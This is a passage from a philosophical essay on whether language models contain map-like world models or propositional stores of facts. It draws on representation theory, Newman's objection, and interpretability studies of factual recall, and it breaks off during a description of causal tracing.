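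The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls idealisations that work in this way "felicitous falsehoods". She holds that people can understand a subject through false claims if those claims are close enough to the truth for the purpose and highlight features that the real thing shares. An accurate description of a particular pendulum, including the air currents around it and the stretch of its string, could make the relation between length and period harder to see.

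Those who hold that knowledge must be true can reply that the knowledge lies in true statements about how well the model fits. A physicist who uses the pendulum formula, which treats the string as weightless, need only believe that the formula is right to within about 1% for a heavy bob on a light string, with swings of less than 20 degrees. That is an ordinary true proposition. On this view, a model is a tool for arriving at true statements, and we don't need a new kind of knowledge to explain its success.

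We can test this reply on the four cities. If we round their latitudes to 51, 49, 46 and 43, all four numbers are slightly wrong, but all six comparisons between the cities are still right. The map's owner may know that each figure is within half a degree of the truth, and if she does, the reply describes her knowledge well. The program that uses the map contains no statement about the margin of error, yet it still orders Lyon and Marseille correctly. It would also fail predictably on Marseille and Perpignan, which it can't separate because Perpignan is only 0.6 degrees further south and also rounds to 43. The reply therefore explains what someone knows when she understands a model's limits, but it is less convincing for a system that uses a model successfully without representing those limits.

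### What is a language model a model of?

Scientists' models represent targets. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what target language models have, since they are also models, at least in name. The answer depends on what makes anything represent its target. Ruyant favours norms of appropriate use over similarity, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon, and over the user's intention, because someone who tries to get around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing it, whatever she intends. These norms may come from a model's makers, from institutions or from established practice.

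He gives three reasons to deny that language models represent the world directly:

- Their tokens often aren't meaningful units. Some networks split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these pieces can't stand for pieces of the world.
- Developers train them on texts. A network trained on data about molecules represents molecules, so one trained on texts should represent something linguistic.
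- Their makers call them models of language.

Ruyant concludes that each language model represents a class of appropriate texts, and that its developers decide what counts as appropriate. They do this first when they clean the training data, for example by removing texts that contain blacklisted words and rating the quality of texts by their similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They then do it further when they use human feedback to turn the network into a helpful assistant. On this account, a user who asks a chatbot about Lyon is using a tool to work out how a certain kind of imaginary conversation would go, and she uses her own imagination to connect that conversation to the actual city.

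The argument from tokens seems weak, because the written name "Marseille" refers to the city even though its letters don't stand for parts of it. The argument from training is better, but people also learn about distant cities from texts. Ruyant himself accepts that texts reflect the world well enough to support inferences about it. The third reason depends on whose norms count. Many people use chatbots to look up facts. Ruyant regards this as misuse that vendors encourage, and thinks people mostly use the networks for language tasks. But if looking up facts has become established practice, his own theory could imply that language models represent the world after all.

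Whichever norms apply determine what the whole network represents for the people who use it. A network could represent texts in that sense and still contain an arrangement of cities by latitude that helps it predict those texts. Ruyant discusses a similar finding about grammar. Researchers found that distances between word vectors in the language model BERT matched distances in the tree diagrams that linguists draw for sentences. He accepts that parts of a network may resemble the structure of language, but denies that the resemblance determines what the network represents, partly because ordinary users don't exploit it. Whether the network itself exploits it is a separate question.

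Ladyman and Nefdt also take language as the target, but are interested in what scientists can learn. They argue that language models are scientific models of language because they capture some of its "modal structure". By this they mean facts about what could, must or would probably happen, including causes, laws and statistical patterns. A model can capture some of this structure and leave out the mechanism. Kepler's model of the solar system, for example, correctly implies that Venus shows phases like the Moon's, though it includes no forces.

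Ladyman and Nefdt draw part of their evidence from grammar. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer. In 2016, Tal Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether verbs would be singular or plural, and it was right 99% of the time. With up to four distracting nouns between the subject and the verb, it was still right 82% of the time. Ladyman and Nefdt also cite evidence from later language models about how meanings combine and how speakers imply things. They place language models somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the solar system, because the networks describe patterns in how people use language without revealing what produces them.

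In this sense, a network can be a useful model for linguists without containing a model that it uses. Even the phrase counter that answered the question about Lyon would be such a model to a small degree. A linguist could learn something about English from its tallies, because they predict which words tend to come next in texts it has never processed.

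## When does an internal structure represent something?

Rats probably do contain a model that they use. In the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, each "place cell" is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots tend to excite one another, so they are often active together. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes the resulting structure-preserving mapping, in which cells correspond to places and a strong tendency to be active together corresponds to closeness. The relation between cells can differ from the relation between places, just as "greater than" corresponded to "north of" in the table of latitudes.

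Place cells can also fire in sequence when the rat is asleep or planning a route. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, explain that these sequences correspond to routes the rat could take. Suppose the cells for the nest excite those for a corridor, which excite those for the food, and a second chain links the nest to the food through five other places. A process that followed both chains could pick the shorter route before the rat moved. It is still a hypothesis that rats plan in exactly this way.

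According to structural accounts of representation, the cells represent the maze partly because of this mapping. Robert Cummins, Chris Swoyer, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, William Ramsey (one of the three philosophers behind Network A) and Nicholas Shea have defended versions of this view. Some structuralists think all representation works this way, while others allow alternatives such as correlation. They also disagree about what else a representation needs. O'Brien and Opie say the system must interpret the structure. Ramsey says we must need the resemblance to explain the system's success, and Shea says the system must be able to exploit the resemblance. Artiga (2026), who doubts that the concept of structural representation can serve its purpose, quotes Gualtiero Piccinini as saying there is "an emerging consensus" in favour of the structural approach.

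### Newman's objection

Few of these philosophers think a mapping is enough by itself. Max Newman showed why in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions, meaning we know that some relation holds among its parts in a certain pattern, but not what that relation is.

We learn almost nothing from this, as comparing the north–south order of Lille, Paris, Lyon and Marseille with a kitchen drawer containing a corkscrew, a fork, a knife and a spoon shows.

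1. Pair the corkscrew with Lille, the fork with Paris, the knife with Lyon and the spoon with Marseille.
2. Since a relation is just a set of ordered pairs, we can make one by collecting every pair of utensils in which the first one's city is north of the second one's, such as (corkscrew, fork).
3. Call this set R. One utensil bears R to another exactly when the first one's city is north of the second one's, so the drawer has the same structure as the cities.

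Any four objects, whatever they are, form 16 ordered pairs, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible two-place relations among them. These include every pattern that a two-place relation on four objects can have. If we say only that *some* relation among the objects has a given structure, we therefore say nothing about them except how many there are. A larger collection also contains a copy of the structure as a part.

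Newman argued that excluding artificial relations such as R would not help, because a genuine relation with the right pattern can always be found. In the drawer, for example, R holds between two utensils exactly when the first one's name comes earlier in the alphabet. Russell could insist that the relation be an important one, but Newman saw no way to judge a relation's importance when we know only which objects it links.

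Philosophers still disagree about how badly this damages Russell's theory. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis denies that the charge of triviality shows that structural knowledge is uninformative. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* defends a reply that defines relations by their meaning ("in intension") rather than as sets of pairs.

Researchers who study neural networks are in a better position than Russell, because they can specify both the relation in the network and the relation in the world before they look. Newman accepted that a claim about structure is informative when it concerns a definite relation. Suppose a researcher predicts that a particular number in a network's activations rises with latitude, and that number then puts 20 cities in the correct order. The probability of getting this order by chance is 1/20!, or about one in 2.4 billion billion.

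But if she has to search for the right direction with a probe, Newman's problem returns, because a weighted sum of 4,000 activations can normally fit any latitudes, real or invented, for 1,000 cities. Only the test on cities she left out when fitting the probe can count as evidence.

### Exploitation

An internal structure can match something in the world without the system using that match. Shea imagines that the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in colour, and that these colours happen to mirror some relation among things in the person's environment. The colours don't represent that relation, because no process in the brain responds to them.

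The usual repair is to require exploitation, which means that the system uses the match in a way that explains its success. Williams quotes a summary by Jonny Lee and Daniel Calder, who say that a structural representation explains something when three conditions hold:

- The system undertakes a task, such as finding food in a maze.
- The outcome depends on a mechanism with a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, as the place cells resemble the maze.
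- Success depends on how close the resemblance is.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski interpret the last condition causally. If an experimenter could alter a rat's place cells so that they matched a familiar maze less closely, the rat should get worse at finding the food, in proportion to the distortion. A critic might object that the cells cause the rat's success and the resemblance does not, since nobody can change the resemblance without changing the cells or the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the cells affect what the rat does, but whether it succeeds also depends on the maze. If the experimenter altered the cells and rebuilt the maze to match, the rat would take a different path and find the food as easily as before.

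They add that more resemblance helps only up to a point, because a very detailed map is costly to use and may predict badly.

The same condition separates maps from detectors. A thermostat may contain a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. Similar temperatures produce similar curves, so the strip's possible shapes mirror the possible temperatures. But the thermostat would work just as well if the strip's shape at 33 degrees were closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34, as long as each shape still switched the heating correctly. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also point out that people can use a map when its target is absent, for instance to plan a trip, whereas a detector only reacts.

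The program that answers questions from a list of sentences is like the thermostat in this respect. It would give the same answers if we replaced each sentence with an arbitrary code number, as long as we coded the questions the same way. But if we shuffled the latitudes among the cities, the program that uses a map would start making mistakes.

Some philosophers would also apply the structural account to propositions. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on Shea's book, argues that predication, or attributing a property or relation to something, is a form of structural representation. "Lyon is north of Marseille" might then represent the cities partly because the order of the names reflects which city is further north. Even if this is right, lists still differ from maps, because a program with a map exploits relations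 between the map's parts, while a program that parsed a list's sentences might exploit only the structure within each one.

### The octopus

Unlike rats in a maze, many language models only receive and produce text. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a system could learn the form of language but never its meaning. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It doesn't understand English, but it notices which signals tend to occur in similar contexts. Eventually it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers, imitating the other speaker's replies.

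The octopus's replies may seem sensible, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the speaker's signals about coconuts to the objects themselves. Bender and Koller think text-only language models are in the same position.

Williams observes that the octopus example is most persuasive if we assume that a representation can be about things only through causal or informational contact with them. One could reply that the octopus has indirect contact, because its internal states correlate with the word "coconut", which correlates with coconuts. He thinks this reply is hard to defend, since people constantly talk about things that are absent, past or fictional.

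The structural reply holds that a system can represent things it has had no contact with. Anders Søgaard has argued that the internal arrangements of language models correspond to arrangements in the world, and that this could connect their words to things. If the octopus had arranged its signals to mirror the relations among coconuts, palms and beaches, the arrangement could be about the island even though the octopus had never been there.

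### Williams's argument

Williams thinks this reply could work, but that a match alone isn't enough to support it. Researchers have found that activations for colour words, places and dates partly match the colours, places and dates themselves. He describes two ways to explain this match without claiming that the networks represent these things.

The match between a network's internal structure and the colours may be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with language. People use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words reflect the similarities between colours. A network that used only those statistics would match the colours too, much as a photocopy of a road map matches the roads.

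Williams first asks whether later processing is sensitive to the relations in a network's internal arrangement, to find out whether the network exploits the match between that arrangement and the world. His best evidence comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who gave a language model the capital of France as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. Certain layers added a particular vector to the activations, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers inserted the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to produce "Beijing" for China and "Mogadishu" for Somalia. The insertion had no effect in 37% of cases.

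Building on this finding, Williams speculates that the network might compute the step from France to Paris and then take the same step from Poland. If so, its answer would depend on a relation between points in activation space, and not only on the points themselves. Sensitivity to one relation doesn't imply sensitivity to others, such as distance, so researchers have to test each one.

He then asks whether the system's success depends on its structure matching the world. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could happen to mirror distances between asteroids, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies. Which match matters depends on the task, and this raises the octopus problem again. If a language model's task is to produce likely text, a match with text seems to be enough.

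Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people still write "Warsaw". A language model trained before the move outputs "Warsaw" too. It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict the next word.

Williams chooses between these descriptions by looking at the network's history, an approach he takes from Shea. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things, but they evolved to do so because those things were usually food. Their task is therefore to catch food, and a frog that catches something inedible has failed.

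Language models first learn to predict the next token in existing texts. Training adjusts the weights according to the probability the network gave the actual next token. This process doesn't penalise a false continuation if it is the likeliest one. Many networks then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, often for helpfulness and honesty, and a second network learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. Williams argues that false answers lose out at this stage because they are false. A network trained this way can have the task of answering correctly, while one trained only on prediction has the task of producing probable text.

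This may overestimate human feedback. Raters reward answers they believe are true, and raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would keep rewarding "Warsaw". By the reasoning about the frog, the network's task could be to please raters. Williams could respond that raters judge what an answer means, and that their judgements track the facts well enough to make the task about the world. The objection is also weaker when a program checks the answers, as it can in arithmetic.

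The training task doesn't determine which match the network uses. A network trained only on prediction might use facts about the world as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capitals and adjust its answer towards a likely mistake. It might equally rely on which names of countries and cities occur together. Reinforcement learning gives more reason to expect a structure that tracks the world, but it doesn't guarantee one.

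Williams therefore proposes an experiment in which researchers would adjust the arrangement of activations at some layer, in one condition to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and in another to fit the statistics of the words more closely. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". If fitting the real pairs improves performance more than fitting the word statistics, that is evidence that the network exploits the match with the world. Better performance means more probable answers for a network trained only on prediction, and more accurate answers for one trained on human feedback.

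Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the activations for a city away from its true position. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the true position helped only slightly. Williams thinks the researchers should have scored the models on probability instead of truth, because both had trained only on prediction. He also notes that the researchers didn't test the rival arrangement based on word statistics, which might have had just as large an effect.

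### An operational definition

Li and colleagues approach the problem as experimenters. They want a definition of "world model" that researchers can apply without first settling what a network's task is. Let *w* be the state of the world and *z* the activations that the network computes from data about it, such as a text. The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, *g* and *φ*, such that

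*g*(*z*) ≈ *φ*(*w*)

For latitude, *g* could be a linear probe and *φ* could be looking a city up in an atlas. The functions have to be simple for the same reason probes do. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, Li and colleagues suggest choosing a *φ* that people can understand.

They add further conditions to exclude uninteresting cases:

- A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could read the same information directly from the input.
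- It is *emergent* if no comparably simple function could read it from the output. A network that developers trained to report sentiment will obviously contain information about sentiment.
- It is *causal* if its state predicts some aspect of the output, including when researchers intervene on it.

The main example Li and colleagues give is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron's activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when Radford's team fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues treat this neuron as a causal world model of the reviewer's feelings.

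Li and colleagues' criteria are in some ways stricter than Lee and Calder's. Place cells could satisfy Lee and Calder's conditions even if no simple function recovered the maze from them. If a user pasted a table of latitudes into a prompt, a network might copy it internally and exploit the copy to answer questions. Lee and Calder could count the copy as a structural representation, but Li and colleagues would not count it as learned. Similarly, a network trained to output latitudes could exploit an internal map that was not emergent.

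The definition is looser about structure. It doesn't require relations among internal items to mirror relations among external ones, and the sentiment neuron has only a single value. By Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's standards, that neuron may be only a detector. Li and colleagues also don't require a network to simulate the effects of actions, as a rat may do when it plans a route. They accept "local" world models, which operate only on certain topics, and suspect that general-purpose systems contain nothing more comprehensive.

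The definition is also less strict about whether a representation's accuracy explains the network's success. Setting the sentiment neuron to a fixed value changes what the network writes, which shows that later processing is sensitive to it. Lee and Calder would also want to know whether the network predicts reviews better because the neuron matches reviewers' feelings. The definition doesn't exclude Williams's by-product either. A direction that tracked how northern a city sounds in texts would satisfy the equation for latitude wherever texts and the atlas agree, so researchers would need to test it on places such as Rome, where the two may differ.

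## How could one tell the two apart?

Suppose researchers find that a network contains an arrangement of places by latitude and uses it to answer questions about north and south. A critic could still say that the network represents propositions and that a map is just one way of representing them.

### The case that maps are propositional

A table that gives Lyon's latitude as 45.8 degrees and Marseille's as 43.3 is accurate in some possible worlds and inaccurate in others, such as those where Lyon is a Mediterranean port. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, then the set of worlds where the table is accurate is a proposition. Boyle observes in *Mapping the minds of others* that, on this view, presumably all representational states express propositions. Chalmers counts maps as propositional attitudes in his generalised sense, and gives the example of a mouse with a map-like representation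 of places.

Some philosophers think human beliefs are map-like too. Frank Ramsey (not the William Ramsey of Network A) called belief a map by which we steer. Lewis took up the remark in *Reduction of Mind* (1994), and David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson defended a similar view two years later. On such a view, a person has one large representation of how things are, and to say that she believes Lyon is north of Marseille is to describe one feature of it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson point out that someone could cut a map into many different jigsaws, with no set of pieces more basic than another. If beliefs are like this, there is no natural way to count them, and nobody should expect to find each one stored separately. A map in a network would then be evidence that the network has beliefs. *Mapping content*, by contrast, argues that the cognitive maps mammals use to navigate probably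 differ from beliefs in structure, and so are probably non-conceptual.

In *Mental Maps*, Blumson argues that maps and sentences have more structure in common than most philosophers realise. He is addressing the debate over Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis, that people think in sentences of an internal language. Fodor argued that this would explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. But anyone who can understand a map of Melbourne with Collingwood east of Fitzroy can also understand one with Fitzroy east of Collingwood. A few rules can also give maps indefinitely many meanings. If each contour line is 10 metres higher than the one outside it, a reader who knows the height of the outermost ring can work out the height of any number of rings inside it.

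### Same content, different mechanism

In *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, Camp (2018) agrees that maps can be true or false, but objects that the possible-worlds view makes the question trivial because it counts almost anything with accuracy conditions as propositional. One could turn a photograph into a very long sentence by listing every pixel's colour, but people would use the two very differently. Camp therefore compares representations by how users get information out of them and how changing one part affects the rest. She discusses paper maps and defers the question of minds, but researchers can ask the same questions about a network.

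This also causes trouble for Chalmers's thought log. Suppose one network stores *p* and works out "*p* or *q*" from it whenever a user asks, while another stores "*p* or *q*" separately. Critics have objected that a log of stored beliefs would list "*p* or *q*" for both networks, even though they work differently. If researchers then edited *p* to make it false, the first network might change its answer about "*p* or *q*" while the second kept the old one, and nothing in the log would have predicted the difference. Chalmers could reply that a log of active judgements would show the first network judging *p* on the way to its answer. The objection is therefore most serious for the log of stored beliefs. One could add a record of how much computation each answer takes, but a description of the circuits would already contain that information.

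Gareth Evans, who proposed the generality constraint, suggested a way to distinguish mechanisms like these. In Evans's example, as Blumson describes it, a language has ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. Someone could understand the language through 20 rules, one for each word, or through 100 rules, one for each sentence. She would interpret the sentences the same way in both cases, but the cases would differ in which sentences she learns or forgets together. If she forgets one name and stops understanding ten sentences at once, she was probably using the 20 rules. Similarly, if damage to one part of a network disrupts every comparison that involves Lyon, those comparisons probably share a part.

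### What a map cannot leave open

Suppose someone learns only that an invented town, Orvane, is north of Marseille. She can add that sentence to a list, but to put Orvane on the map she has to enter a latitude, and any latitude she chooses will also settle whether Orvane is north of Lyon, which she doesn't know. She could enter a range, "above 43.3 degrees", but if she later corrects Marseille's latitude, she will have to correct the range separately.

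Another option is to keep several maps, as do the robots Rescorla (2009) discusses in *Cognitive maps and the language of thought*. Blumson reports that such a robot assigns probabilities to maps and updates them as it moves, and that Rescorla thinks these calculations don't use logical structure such as "and" or "every". Blumson replies that a robot could assign probabilities to sentences in the same way, so the difference comes from using probability, not from using maps.

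Keeping several maps can take a lot of computing resources. To represent only that Lyon is north of Marseille, a program could divide its probability equally among the 12 north-to-south orders of the four cities that put Lyon north of Marseille. With ten cities, it would need 1,814,400 orders to represent the same fact, which a single sentence can express.

Statements with "some" and "every" raise similar problems. A mapmaker can't record that someone in a red shirt is carrying a gun without putting the person somewhere. To show that everyone in a red shirt is carrying a gun, she has to put a gun with each red shirt on the map and trust readers to assume there are no other red shirts. Camp thinks this is because a marker on a map can only mean that the thing it represents is at that place, whereas a sentence can apply almost any predicate to almost any subject.

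Mapmakers can add conventions, such as using stripes of two colours to show that a region contains one thing or the other. But Camp thinks the "or" then comes from what the mapmaker has decided stripes mean, not from how the map's parts fit together. Blumson points to the diagrams of the logician Charles Sanders Peirce, who circled a statement to negate it and put statements side by side to assert them both. To express "A or B", one circles each statement separately and then draws a third circle around both. Negation and conjunction are enough to define every connective in elementary logic, so diagrams can express logic. But Peirce's circle works like the word "not" rather than mirroring a relation between places.

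Ordinary maps seem to express some negative facts by leaving things out. If grey marks mountains and a map has a gap between two grey areas, most readers conclude that there is a gap in the mountains. According to Blumson, Rescorla argued in another 2009 paper, *Predication and Cartographic Representation*, that the gap is part of what the map represents. That would make grey unlike a predicate, since "Portugal is mountainous" doesn't mean that Spain isn't. Blumson thinks readers infer the gap because a cooperative mapmaker would have coloured any mountains there. Camp's example supports this explanation in at least some cases. If someone sketches the route to a party and marks a gas station just before a crucial turn, nobody concludes that there are no other gas stations. It would be equally unsafe to assume that a network represents something as absent just because it has no representation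 of it.

### Storing and moving 100 cities

Suppose 100 cities all have different latitudes. If a list has one statement for each pair, recording which city is further north, it needs

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 = (100 × 99)/2 = 4,950 statements

whereas a line needs 100 positions. The difference is smaller in bits, because each statement only has to record a yes or no, while it takes seven bits to distinguish 100 positions. That makes 4,950 bits for the list and 700 for the line. With 1,000 cities, the list needs 499,500 bits and the line about 10,000.

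Part of the reason the list takes more space is that it can hold contradictions. Four cities form six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to fill in the six yes-or-no answers, but only 24 possible orders of the cities. The other 40 ways each contain a loop that no set of four latitudes can produce, such as Lille north of Paris, Paris north of Marseille, and Marseille north of Lille.

If the city in 30th place from the north turns out to belong in 70th, 40 of the 99 statements about it are wrong, because it has to pass 40 other cities. The list's owner has to find and correct all 40, and if she stops halfway the list may contradict itself. On the map, she changes one latitude. (If she had stored each city's rank instead, she would have had to renumber 41 cities.) Camp regards this as the clearest difference between the two formats. When someone moves a marker on a paper map, its relations to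 all the other markers change at once, and it is physically impossible to draw a map on which only some of them have changed.

However, a program that can reason needs far fewer statements. It could store 99, each saying that one city is north of the next, and derive the other 4,851 comparisons. Moving the city from 30th to 70th place would then mean replacing only three statements. So a compact store that is easy to edit is not necessarily a map. The reasoning program does more work to answer a question, though. Comparing the first city with the last takes it 98 steps of inference, whereas a program that stores latitudes needs only one comparison.

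The two designs also make different errors. Suppose each latitude on the map is slightly wrong, with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree. The error in the difference between two latitudes then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 degrees. For two cities *d* degrees apart, the probability of getting their order wrong is

Φ(−*d*/1.41)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve to the left of a value. This is about 11% for Lille and Paris, which are 1.7 degrees apart, and 4% for Lyon and Marseille, which are 2.5 degrees apart. For Lille and Marseille, 7.3 degrees apart, it is about one in eight million.

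A program that relies on a chain of statements should have more trouble comparing distant cities than neighbouring ones. If each of the 99 statements has a 2% chance of being missing, the program has a 98% chance of having the one it needs to compare two neighbours. To compare the cities at the two ends, it needs all 99, and the chance of having them is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%.

### Predictions

The table compares a structural model, which gives each city one position, with a store of separate statements that does little inference. The last column shows whether some other design could produce the same result as the structural model.

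| Test | Separate statements | Structural model | Could another design match the structural model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the question: "Is Marseille south of Lyon?" | May fail unless the reversed statement is also in the store | Succeeds, using the same two positions | Yes, with a rule linking "north" and "south" |
| Edit one fact about Lyon | Only that statement changes | Every comparison that depends on Lyon's position changes | Yes, if it derives related answers afresh |
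| Ask about a pair absent from training | No stored answer | Succeeds if it has a position for each city | Yes, if other statements connect the two cities |
| Look at the errors | Unrelated to distance, and possibly contradictory | Mostly between nearby cities, and consistent with one another | Partly, since word statistics may also confuse neighbours |
| Teach only a negative fact, such as "Orvane is not north of Lyon" | Stores it and leaves the rest open | Needs a position or a range, and may answer questions it has no information about | Yes, if it guesses when it lacks information |
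| Shift an internal value for Lyon gradually southwards | No such value to shift | Answers change one after another as Lyon passes each city | Only if it derives its answers from a single stored latitude for Lyon |

The firmest predictions are about what each simple design cannot do. A bare list can only guess about a pair it doesn't contain, and a program that only compares fixed latitudes can't give answers that form a loop. A language model might still produce a loop if it read the same latitudes differently depending on the wording, so researchers should keep the wording constant when they look for one.

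Success on the first three tests rules out a bare list of statements, but not a store of statements with good inference. The pattern of errors can help distinguish such a store from a structural model. Imprecise positions in a model cause confusion between neighbouring cities, whereas a chain of statements with missing links fails most often on distant ones. But texts probably describe neighbouring cities in similar ways, so confusion between them could also come from word statistics.

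Gradually shifting Lyon's latitude is the most specific test. If the program uses a structural model, then as the value falls from 45.8 towards 43 degrees, it should first place Lyon south of Bordeaux (44.8), then south of Nice (43.7), and only later south of Marseille (43.3). It should also keep placing Paris north of Bordeaux. Editing a single statement comparing two cities would not normally produce this sequence.

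A system could still pass the tests in the table by storing 100 statements such as "Lyon's latitude is 45.8 degrees" and doing arithmetic on them. Each statement expresses a proposition, but the numbers also match the north-south order of the cities, and the system uses that order, so it has both propositions and a structural model. The tests are best at distinguishing a system that stores relations between cities one at a time from a system that derives them from something it stores about each city.

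Failures are also informative, but they may rule out less than they seem to. *Computation and cognitive maps* discusses desert ants whose navigation violates symmetry, the rule that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. It proposes that the ants use a cognitive graph, a middle ground between a map with consistent distances and nothing map-like. A graph that stores the path in each direction separately could include the path from A to B but lack the path from B to A. Failure on a reversed question therefore counts against a line of latitudes, but not against every structural model.

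The features of a sentence-like format also don't have to occur together. *The best game in town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2022) lists six, including logical operators and role-filler independence. Role-filler independence means that an item stays the same whichever role it plays, as *Lyon* should in both "Lyon is north of Marseille" and "Marseille is north of Lyon". A network could have this feature and still be unable to store a negative fact on its own.

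Mixed systems are harder to detect. A network might compare most cities by position but store separate answers for pairs whose positions are too close to distinguish, such as Marseille and Perpignan. Changing Marseille's position in the network would then change most answers about it, but not its comparison with Perpignan. A network might also have derived many comparisons from positions during training and then stored the common ones as separate facts. Changing one city's position would then affect only the answers about rarely discussed pairs. Researchers who tested only famous cities could easily conclude that the network had no map.

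## How does a language model recall a single fact?

A map works well for facts about north and south because a place's position determines whether it is north or south of many others. No similar structure determines which instrument Miles Davis played, so a network that outputs "trumpet" must have retained that fact, or something close to it, from its training.

Researchers usually write a single fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). These triples look much like entries in a list of statements. Chalmers cites *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), one of the main studies of how networks store facts, as existing work on propositional interpretability. But triples are the researchers' notation, and a network may store the facts in some other form.

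### From "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "Paris"

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps that lead from a prompt like this one to the answer.

1. Facts about the subject gather at its last token, "Tower", which is the first position where the whole name is available. The early feed-forward parts supply most of them. Since "is in" comes later in the prompt, nothing at "Tower" indicates which fact the answer will need, and these layers add many, perhaps including Paris, iron and Gustave Eiffel.
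2. Information about the relation, "is in", reaches the final position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers, working at the final position, extract the matching attribute from "Tower".

The evidence comes from two older networks, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers), each tested on about 1,200 prompts that it already completed correctly. Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to chosen tokens, a few neighbouring layers at a time. When they blocked the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt mattered in earlier layers, where it lowered the probability by 35% to 45%. The relation therefore seems to reach the final position before the attribute does.

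The researchers converted the residual stream at the subject's last token into a ranking of the vocabulary, as the network does after its last layer, to see what information had gathered there. For "Iron Man", the top words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it, even after the researchers removed common words. Switching off early feed-forward parts reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

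For 68% of the prompts, the eventual answer was the top-ranked word in attention's output at the final position in at least one layer. The same answer had ranked about 1,000th on average at the subject's last token, so attention was selecting an attribute rather than copying the most prominent one.

The ranking method is approximate, especially in early layers. It also doesn't show how the words relate to the subject. The phrase counter from the example about Lyon would also associate "Iron Man" with "Stark", without recording that Stark is his surname.

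### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, had earlier proposed an account of how the feed-forward part could look something up. The first of its two weight matrices consists of vectors called keys, and the second contains one vector, called a value, for each key. If *x* is the input at some position, the output (without constant terms) is

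FF(*x*) = f(*x*·*k*₁)*v*₁ + f(*x*·*k*₂)*v*₂ + … + f(*x*·*k*ₙ)*v*ₙ

The product *x*·*k* measures how well the input matches a key. In the simplest version, f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each value then contributes to the output in proportion to how well its key matches the input.

Suppose a layer has two entries, and its vectors have only two numbers each:

| | Key | Value | Effect of the value |
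|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | Favours "Paris" |
| Entry 2 | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | Favours "Rome" |

If the input at the end of "the Eiffel Tower" is (3, 1), it matches the keys with strengths 3 and −1, and f turns the −1 into 0. The output is 3 × (2, 0) = (6, 0), which favours only Paris. If the input at the end of "the Colosseum" is (1, 2), the strengths are 1 and 3. The output is (2, 0) + (0, 6) = (2, 6), which mostly favours Rome but also supports Paris a little.

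A real layer mixes far more entries. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer network that was trained on Wikipedia articles and had 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 training passages that best matched each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in those passages. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers were more often about topics, such as television shows.

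A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the keys in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single value. This is closer to the shared weights of Network A than to a list with one fact per entry. Still, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the individual entries are almost as easy to interpret as the features that researchers extract with a second network, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

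### Causal tracing and the rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues wanted to know which of a network's many activations matter for a given fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. The network completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save its activations.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer.
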